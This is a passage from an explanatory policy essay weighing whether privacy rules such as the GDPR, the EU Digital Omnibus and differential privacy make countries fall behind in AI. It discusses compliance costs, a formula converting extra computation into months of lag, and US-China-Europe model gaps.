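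In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman compared investment in young technology companies in the EU and the United States. In a 2018 version, they estimated that the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the amount raised in an average deal by 39.6%. Comparing the EU with the United States accounts for worldwide swings in investment, but a boom only in the United States would still look like a European decline. The study also covers only the first months after the law took effect, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would enforce it.

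Not every study found harm. Demirer and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Zhuo and colleagues that found no short-term effect on the connections between the networks that make up the internet.

### Compliance costs and model quality

These studies measure storage, spending, apps and investment, none of which shows how well a model performs. A company can spend millions on compliance and still train the same model, or lose useful data without spending much.

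Compliance is expensive for small companies. According to surveys cited by Demirer and colleagues, complying with the GDPR costs from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses to $70 million for large ones. Some of these costs, such as employing a data protection officer, hardly depend on a company's size, so they take up a larger share of a start-up's budget. That could reduce the number of European AI companies without affecting the quality of the models the remaining ones build.

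GDPR fines vary even more. Of 1,730 publicly reported fines, a quarter were under €2,000, while one against Meta was €1.2 billion. The maximum is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

Privacy law can also delay training. In June 2024 Meta postponed its plan to train AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts because the Irish regulator asked it to. The training started in May 2025, after the EDPB published its opinion. Eleven months is a long delay in AI, but it affected only one source of data, and Meta continued to train and release models in the meantime.

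To measure the effect on model quality, researchers would need to compare developers with similar computing power, staff and funding that work under different privacy laws. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. The earlier economic studies are good evidence that the GDPR raised costs and weaker evidence that it reduced innovation, but they can't show how much it reduced model quality, if at all.

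### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening some of these rules through the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends several digital laws. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), the Commission presented it as a way to save businesses €5 billion by 2029. Demirer and colleagues' estimate of the GDPR's cost for a single year is more than three times that amount. The figures cover different laws and kinds of cost, but comparing them suggests the package would remove only a small part of the burden.

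The part about AI regulation is already law. It postpones deadlines in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, approved it in June 2026, as reported in EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and it took effect in July.

The part that would change the GDPR is still under negotiation. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information that could be used to identify someone wouldn't always count as personal. White reports that the member states rejected this, and that the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor also objected. The member states instead want rules on pseudonymization, which replaces names and other direct identifiers with codes.

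The member states do support a new article that would explicitly allow companies to use personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without asking for consent. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, notes that many developers already do this, although its legality is disputed. The article would therefore mainly reduce legal risk, and might not give developers much more data. People would keep the right to object, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The member states also want to allow some training on sensitive data, such as health information, with additional safeguards.

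Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the member states' position. Germany had objected mainly to the planned cookie rules, and had also wanted the Commission to assess its proposal's effects in advance.

Stan (2026) found in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that businesses consider the EU's deregulation too slow, while digital-rights groups think it goes too far. In the title of its statement *AI*, the Vienna privacy group noyb calls the reform's new article the "digital expropriation" of Europeans.

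The European Parliament has not yet agreed on its own position, which it needs before it can negotiate with the member states. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy rules alone, according to noyb's *Ranking*. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the opposing camps still disagreed widely in October. Parliament had planned to agree on a position in February 2027, but that date now looks doubtful. In early December, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament had paused its talks after a dispute within its largest group, the center-right EPP.

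### The US ban on noise in official statistics

The EDPB lists differential privacy as a useful safeguard, but the US government has banned it from many official statistics. On June 4, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis to stop adding random noise to anything they publish. The agencies must instead make figures less detailed, for example by rounding them or combining data from several places. As a last resort, they may withhold figures.

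The order's stated reason for banning noise is accuracy. It makes "accurate and objective information" a primary objective and declares any use of noise inconsistent with the department's policies. The concern has some basis, since even Desfontaines, who opposes the ban in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, accepts that statistics from the 2020 census, which used differential privacy, were less accurate than those from 2010.

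The two sides compare differential privacy with different baselines. From 1990 to 2010, the Census Bureau protected people mainly by swapping details between records, but it then discovered that outsiders could reconstruct individual records from the published figures. Federal law requires the Bureau to keep those records confidential, so it had to change its method. Differential privacy made the statistics less accurate than those of the 2010 census, but according to Desfontaines, the Bureau chose it because it kept them more useful than any other method that stopped the attack.

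Statisticians also object that less detailed figures can still reveal secrets. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, a statement cosigned by other leading researchers, illustrates this with a county that has two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. Suppose the Bureau combines figures so that no total covers a single company. With invented numbers, it might publish:

| Group | Employees |
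|---|---|
| Brewery and bottler in North Bend | 55 |
| Brewery and bottler in South Bend | 50 |
| Both breweries | 70 |
| Both bottlers | 35 |

If the North Bend brewery is listed on the stock market and reports that it has 40 employees, anyone can work out the other three counts. The North Bend bottler has 55 − 40 = 15 employees, the South Bend brewery has 70 − 40 = 30, and the South Bend bottler has 50 − 30 = 20. If the Bureau had added a little random noise to each total, the same subtractions would give only rough estimates.

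Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, attributes the order to politics and says the department bypassed legally required procedures. She points to the Center for Renewing America, a group founded by the White House budget director, Russell Vought. In its explainer on the 2020 census, the group complains that differential privacy makes it impossible to determine individuals' citizenship status. This shows what some opponents of differential privacy want, but it doesn't prove why the department issued the order.

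Besides differential privacy, the ban covers swapping and the noise that the Census Bureau has added to its quarterly workforce statistics since 2002. Under its terms, the order doesn't override existing law, so the duty of confidentiality still applies. The Bureau may therefore have to publish fewer detailed figures, and Dwork and Desfontaines expect the statistics to become less useful, less safe or both.

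The order does not affect how American companies train AI models, and it doesn't give them access to census records. It could leave them with less public data if the Bureau withholds local figures that it used to publish with added noise.

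## Must societies that protect privacy fall behind in AI?

The claim that strict privacy protection must leave a country behind in AI combines five assumptions:

1. Protecting people's data makes AI models less capable.
2. Developers can't make up for the loss by spending more or using other data.
3. The leading models depend on the kind of data that the protections restrict.
4. Rival countries don't bear the same cost.
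5. The resulting lag is long enough to matter.

If one of them is false, the country might still fall behind, but nothing would force it to.

### The case that privacy is a handicap

The historian Harari (2018) argued in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* that dictatorships did badly in the 20th century partly because nobody could process so much information in one place, and that AI may remove this weakness. In his view, anyone who can "disregard all privacy concerns" and put everything about a billion people into one database will get "much better algorithms" than someone with partial information on a million people. In his main example, from medicine, a government that forced all citizens to have their DNA sequenced and to share their medical records would gain an immense advantage in genetics over countries that keep such records private.

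Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who used to run Google's business in China, wrote in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers* that since data is the new oil, "China is the new Saudi Arabia" (quoted in CSET's *Messier than Oil*). In the McKinsey Global Institute interview *Kai-Fu Lee's perspectives on two global leaders in artificial intelligence*, he said that most users in China "are willing to trade off some degree of privacy for convenience," which makes data easier to collect. Companies that launch products sooner also collect data sooner and can use it to improve their algorithms. Lee told CBBC, a British-Chinese business council, that Tencent and Alibaba had over a hundred times as much mobile payment data as PayPal.

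Matt Pottinger and David Feith, two former US officials, warned in a 2021 article on the website of CNAS, a Washington think tank, that China keeps its own data away from foreigners while acquiring other countries' data, legally or otherwise. They list Americans' privacy among the things at risk, so their argument supports guarding data more closely.

### What the critics reply

Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese technology, objected that data isn't a single resource of which one country simply has more. MacroPolo's *Much Ado About Data* (2019), which Sheehan wrote, compares China and the United States on five dimensions:

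| Dimension | Ahead in 2019 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Neither clearly | China had 800 million internet users, but Facebook reached 2.3 billion people worldwide and WeChat only 1.1 billion |
| Depth | China | Phones recorded more of daily life, such as meals, bicycle trips and appointments |
| Quality | United States | Records were more reliable, and more of them were digital and well organized |
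| Diversity | United States | American services had users from many more countries and language groups |
| Access to public spaces | China | City governments gave companies data from street cameras |

Sheehan added that AI systems might learn to generate their own training data, as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had done for Go. User data would then matter less, and advanced chips and research talent more. Harari's essay describes a similar program, AlphaZero, which mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself.

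Lee also thought that China was far behind the United States in research and in attracting talent, and that most Chinese business data was not yet fully digital or well organized. Lee expected China to lead mainly in systems that use cameras and sensors.

The economist Roach (2023) pointed out that language models benefit from the free flow of ideas, which creates a dilemma for governments that censor. In *Taking the Wrong Lesson from China's AI Strategy* (2025), the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub at George Washington University accused the US government of copying China's centralized approach to data in the name of AI leadership, putting privacy, security and democratic accountability at risk.

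Another problem with Harari's comparison is that the country without privacy also has a thousand times as many people in its database. A country of 80 million can't get a billion people's records by abolishing privacy, only fuller records on its own 80 million.

Population size matters a great deal if a country insists on strict differential privacy for each person, as McKenna and colleagues' estimates show. A small country with that rule would have good reason to worry about falling behind a large country without it.

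### From extra computation to months of lag

Most comparisons show that protection costs some capability, but a developer may be able to buy it back with more computation. Suppose a protected developer needs k times as much computation as an unprotected one to train an equally good model, but spends only as much as the leaders do. It then gets the result of an unprotected run with 1/k of the computation. The leaders had passed that point some time earlier. If their effective compute grows g-fold a year, they passed it L years ago, where g^L = k. Solving for L gives

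L = ln k / ln g.

Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency gained from better software, which includes algorithms and data. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that computation for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Software progress is much harder to measure. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Multiplying these figures by five gives a yearly growth factor for effective compute, g, of 50, with a range from 10 to 250.

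| Extra computation needed (k) | Lag at g = 10 | Lag at g = 50 | Lag at g = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.6 months | 2.1 months | 1.5 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 7.1 months | 5.0 months |
| 30 times | 17.7 months | 10.4 months | 7.4 months |

Because of the logarithms, even a large error in g changes the lag only moderately. Other estimates of software progress lead to similar results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated about sixfold progress a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites two- to sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests that the computation needed to match an existing capability falls 16- to 60-fold a year, which would favor developers who are catching up.

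The developer could instead avoid the lag by spending k times as much. Doubling the computation may be affordable, but thirty times the cost of a leading training run would be much harder to afford. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, so a thirtyfold increase equals about 2.7 years of that growth.

The formula gives a much shorter lag than the five years Google states for VaultGemma, even though VaultGemma's k was roughly 33. This is because the formula assumes a developer who spends as much as the leaders, while Google compares VaultGemma, which is small for 2025, with GPT-2, which was among the leading language models of 2019. The unprotected Gemma 3 270M performs about as well as VaultGemma, so by Google's measure it would also be about five years behind.

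### When more computation can't close the gap

The formula fails once a private model stops improving with more computation, because no value of k is then large enough. McKenna and colleagues predict that this happens for any fixed number of people and ε. If a rival passed the private model's best possible level in January 2025, the lag will be two years in January 2027 and three in January 2028, however much the developer spends.

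The lag can also grow if k rises over time, which could happen if a private developer can't use some of the improvements that help everyone else. Epoch AI thinks most software progress might come from better data, including artificial text and distillation, but VaultGemma couldn't be distilled from an ordinary teacher model trained on the same private data. If k doubled every year, the lag at g = 50 would lengthen by about two months a year.

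Private training favors smaller models, so it may also benefit less from advances in algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to changes that help more as training runs get larger. Nobody seems to have tested whether private training gets less out of these changes.

The formula also doesn't apply when data minimization removes the only text on a subject, because computation can't replace it.

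### Do the leading models need protected data?

Language models learn mostly from text that anyone can read, and their developers increasingly pay for the rest of the training data. Epoch AI reports that the data vendor Surge AI had more than $1 billion in revenue, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. Some of this money goes to practice environments where models learn to carry out tasks. A company can buy such material even in a country with strict privacy laws, because the people who produce it are paid for the work and know what it is for.

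Face recognition models, by contrast, can't be trained without images of faces. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) tested whether Chinese companies benefited from government surveillance data. They identified 7,837 companies that make face recognition software and matched them to government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Police contracts often gave a company access to surveillance video. One contract in Heilongjiang province required a system that could store and analyze at least 30 million face images.

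The researchers called a contract data-rich if the local area had more surveillance cameras per resident than the median, and data-scarce otherwise. They then compared how many software products companies released before and after their first police contract. Every company in the main comparison had worked for the police, so the difference between the two groups should reflect the extra data more than the general benefits of police contracts, such as money or political connections.

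Over three years, companies with data-rich contracts released about 1.9 more commercial products than those with data-scarce contracts, an increase of 20.2% over their output before the contract. They also released 2.9 more products for governments, an increase of 51.9%. Companies with data-rich contracts tended to be older and better funded, but the two groups' output had followed similar trends before the contracts. The results held when Beraja and colleagues accounted for each company's age, funding and earlier output.

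This is good evidence that access to surveillance data helped these companies create products, but the data was only part of the benefit of working for the police. Companies with data-scarce contracts also increased their commercial output by about 5.8 products over the three years, so the extra data accounts for roughly a quarter of the data-rich group's increase.

The study counts products and doesn't measure how accurate they are. It also compares Chinese companies with each other, so it can't show how much China gained on other countries. Its results may not carry over to language models, because street-camera footage is of little use for training them. An earlier version, *Data-intensive innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2021), warned that surveillance states' demand for AI can distort innovation and draw resources away from other work, even where it promotes growth.

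### Do rivals escape the cost?

Chinese companies are subject to privacy rules. Lee predicted in the CBBC interview that China would eventually adopt something like the GDPR, though probably weaker, and the Personal Information Protection Law took effect in 2021. The law may restrict companies more than it restricts the state. The police contracts that Beraja and colleagues studied all predate it, so they don't show what companies can do now.

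A country's privacy rules can also restrict its rivals to some extent. The GDPR applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, which is why Meta had to postpone training on Europeans' posts. American companies still have an advantage, because they can train on data from people outside the EU under looser rules and then sell the model in Europe. But European companies can get some of the same benefit, for example by starting from an American or Chinese model that anyone may download.

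Rivals may have other handicaps, such as the censorship Roach points to. But China's progress since 2023 suggests that censorship has not prevented its companies from building strong language models.

### How far apart are the countries?

American companies build the most capable AI models. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. In September 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the three highest scores in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

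Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured a shorter lag on a different index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model (one that anyone can download) was Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The comparison covers only public models, so companies may have been further ahead with unreleased ones.

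The gap can change within weeks. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index when Moonshot introduced it in October, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of several other leading American models (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By early December it trailed the top models by 11 to 12 points (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026).

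The size of the gap also depends on the test. Stanford University's annual AI report put the American lead over China at 2.7% in March 2026 and called the performance gap "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Private tests may give a truer picture because developers can't tune their models to questions they haven't seen.

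How far Europe lags is harder to measure. No European model has led Epoch AI's index since 2023, and the leading open models in Raschka's comparison are Chinese and American. The Swiss model Apertus 70B trails a Chinese model of similar size in factual knowledge, but it is a multilingual public project, so it doesn't represent the best that European companies can do.

This ranking doesn't follow the strength of privacy protection. If easy access to personal data were decisive, China should be ahead of the United States. There are also large gaps between companies under the same law. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the American frontier, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

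Other causes have more direct support. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Epoch AI considers computation the main driver of progress. In the lag formula, a tenth of the leaders' computation has the same effect as a k of 10, so at g = 50 it would produce a seven-month lag, the same as China's average. A shortage of that size would be enough to explain the lag, but this doesn't prove that Chinese companies have only a tenth of the computation.

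Talent and money also matter. Lee credited the American lead largely to universities that attract researchers from around the world, and China's progress partly to venture capital and city subsidies.

A company can shorten its lag behind a rival by training on the outputs of the rival's model, a method called distillation. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, the student model kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities but needed only 3% of the computation. It is uncertain how much of Chinese companies' progress comes from distillation. A company in a country with strict privacy rules could train on a foreign model's outputs if the model's terms allowed it, but some of the personal information that the foreign model had memorized might then pass to the new one.

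None of these comparisons isolates the effect of privacy law, but they show that other differences between countries and companies can produce gaps of several months. A European lag of that size therefore wouldn't by itself be evidence against the GDPR.

### How serious is a short lag?

A lag of a few months can matter a great deal in some fields. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, was about three months behind on the index Raschka uses when it was released in July 2026. Moonshot claimed it was comparable to the best American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). But it did much worse when the British and American governments tested its cyberattack ability, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%,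 according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

A country that relies on its own models for defense against cyberattacks could have good reason to fear the ten-month lag in the table, because models are improving quickly. The frontier rises by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, more than the roughly 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If an ability doubles every four months, a model one year behind has only an eighth of it.

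For most other uses, a short lag does less harm. A hospital that gets a better scheduling program three months late loses three months of somewhat better schedules. People can also use models their own country couldn't have built, as many Europeans do. The country still depends on foreign suppliers, who might raise prices or withdraw access, but an open-weight model keeps working once downloaded.

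### If user conversations become the scarce resource

The argument that societies that protect privacy must fall behind in AI would be much stronger if future progress depended on collecting data on how people use AI. Competitors can copy most public text, but they can't copy a company's record of which answers people accepted or corrected.

Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that companies with closed models could use feedback from users' conversations to pull ahead of open-weight developers. They could do this through online reinforcement learning, in which a model keeps adjusting to rewards while people use it. Better models would then attract more users, whose feedback would improve the models further. A country that banned companies from learning from these conversations could fall further behind each year, and extra computation might not help.

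The prediction is about closed and open models, not countries, and privacy law usually limits the use of conversations rather than banning it. Companies could ask people for consent or train with differential privacy, as Google does for its keyboard. The most important open question for this argument is probably whether this would work for a model as large as a leading chatbot.

### Protecting only the sensitive part

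A country that protects privacy might not fall behind, because it doesn't have to protect all data equally. It could let developers train on encyclopedias, court decisions and computer code without differential privacy, and require it only for medical records or private messages. Differential privacy would then mainly limit what a model learns from the sensitive data, and the model's general abilities would stay close to those of a rival country's model.

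Protecting privacy can also make more data available. Hospitals that aren't allowed to pool their scans can often still train a shared model, and Diniz and colleagues found that such a model usually beats one trained at a single site. People may also be more willing to contribute data to a system they trust. A government that ignored privacy could take the records, as in Harari's example, but those records might be worse if patients started hiding symptoms from their doctors.

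This reply is weaker for rare diseases, because differential privacy tends to hide rare cases. A country that pools everyone's DNA and medical records would have more examples of each disease in one place, so Harari may well be right that a country gives something up by keeping records private.

### "Must," "may" and "will somewhat"

Societies that protect privacy must fall behind only if all five assumptions hold for every reasonable way of protecting it. Google's keyboard models are a counterexample for one kind of product, because their privacy protections caused almost no loss in quality that users could notice. For language models in general, the claim also conflicts with how much they learn from public text and purchased data.

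Societies that protect privacy may fall behind in AI, depending on the rules they choose. With current methods, a law requiring strict differential privacy for each person throughout pre-training would probably leave a country's developers far behind. A ban on learning from user conversations might do the same, if those conversations turn out to be as valuable as Interconnects expects. Masking email addresses and respecting websites that refuse crawlers would have a far smaller effect.

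The claim that societies that protect privacy will fall somewhat behind is the hardest to judge. If two countries had the same chips, money and talent, the one with stricter privacy rules would probably build slightly weaker models, at least in medicine and other fields where rare records matter. But no two countries are that alike, and the effect of the rules could easily be smaller than the three-month gap between the best Chinese and American open-weight models in December 2026.
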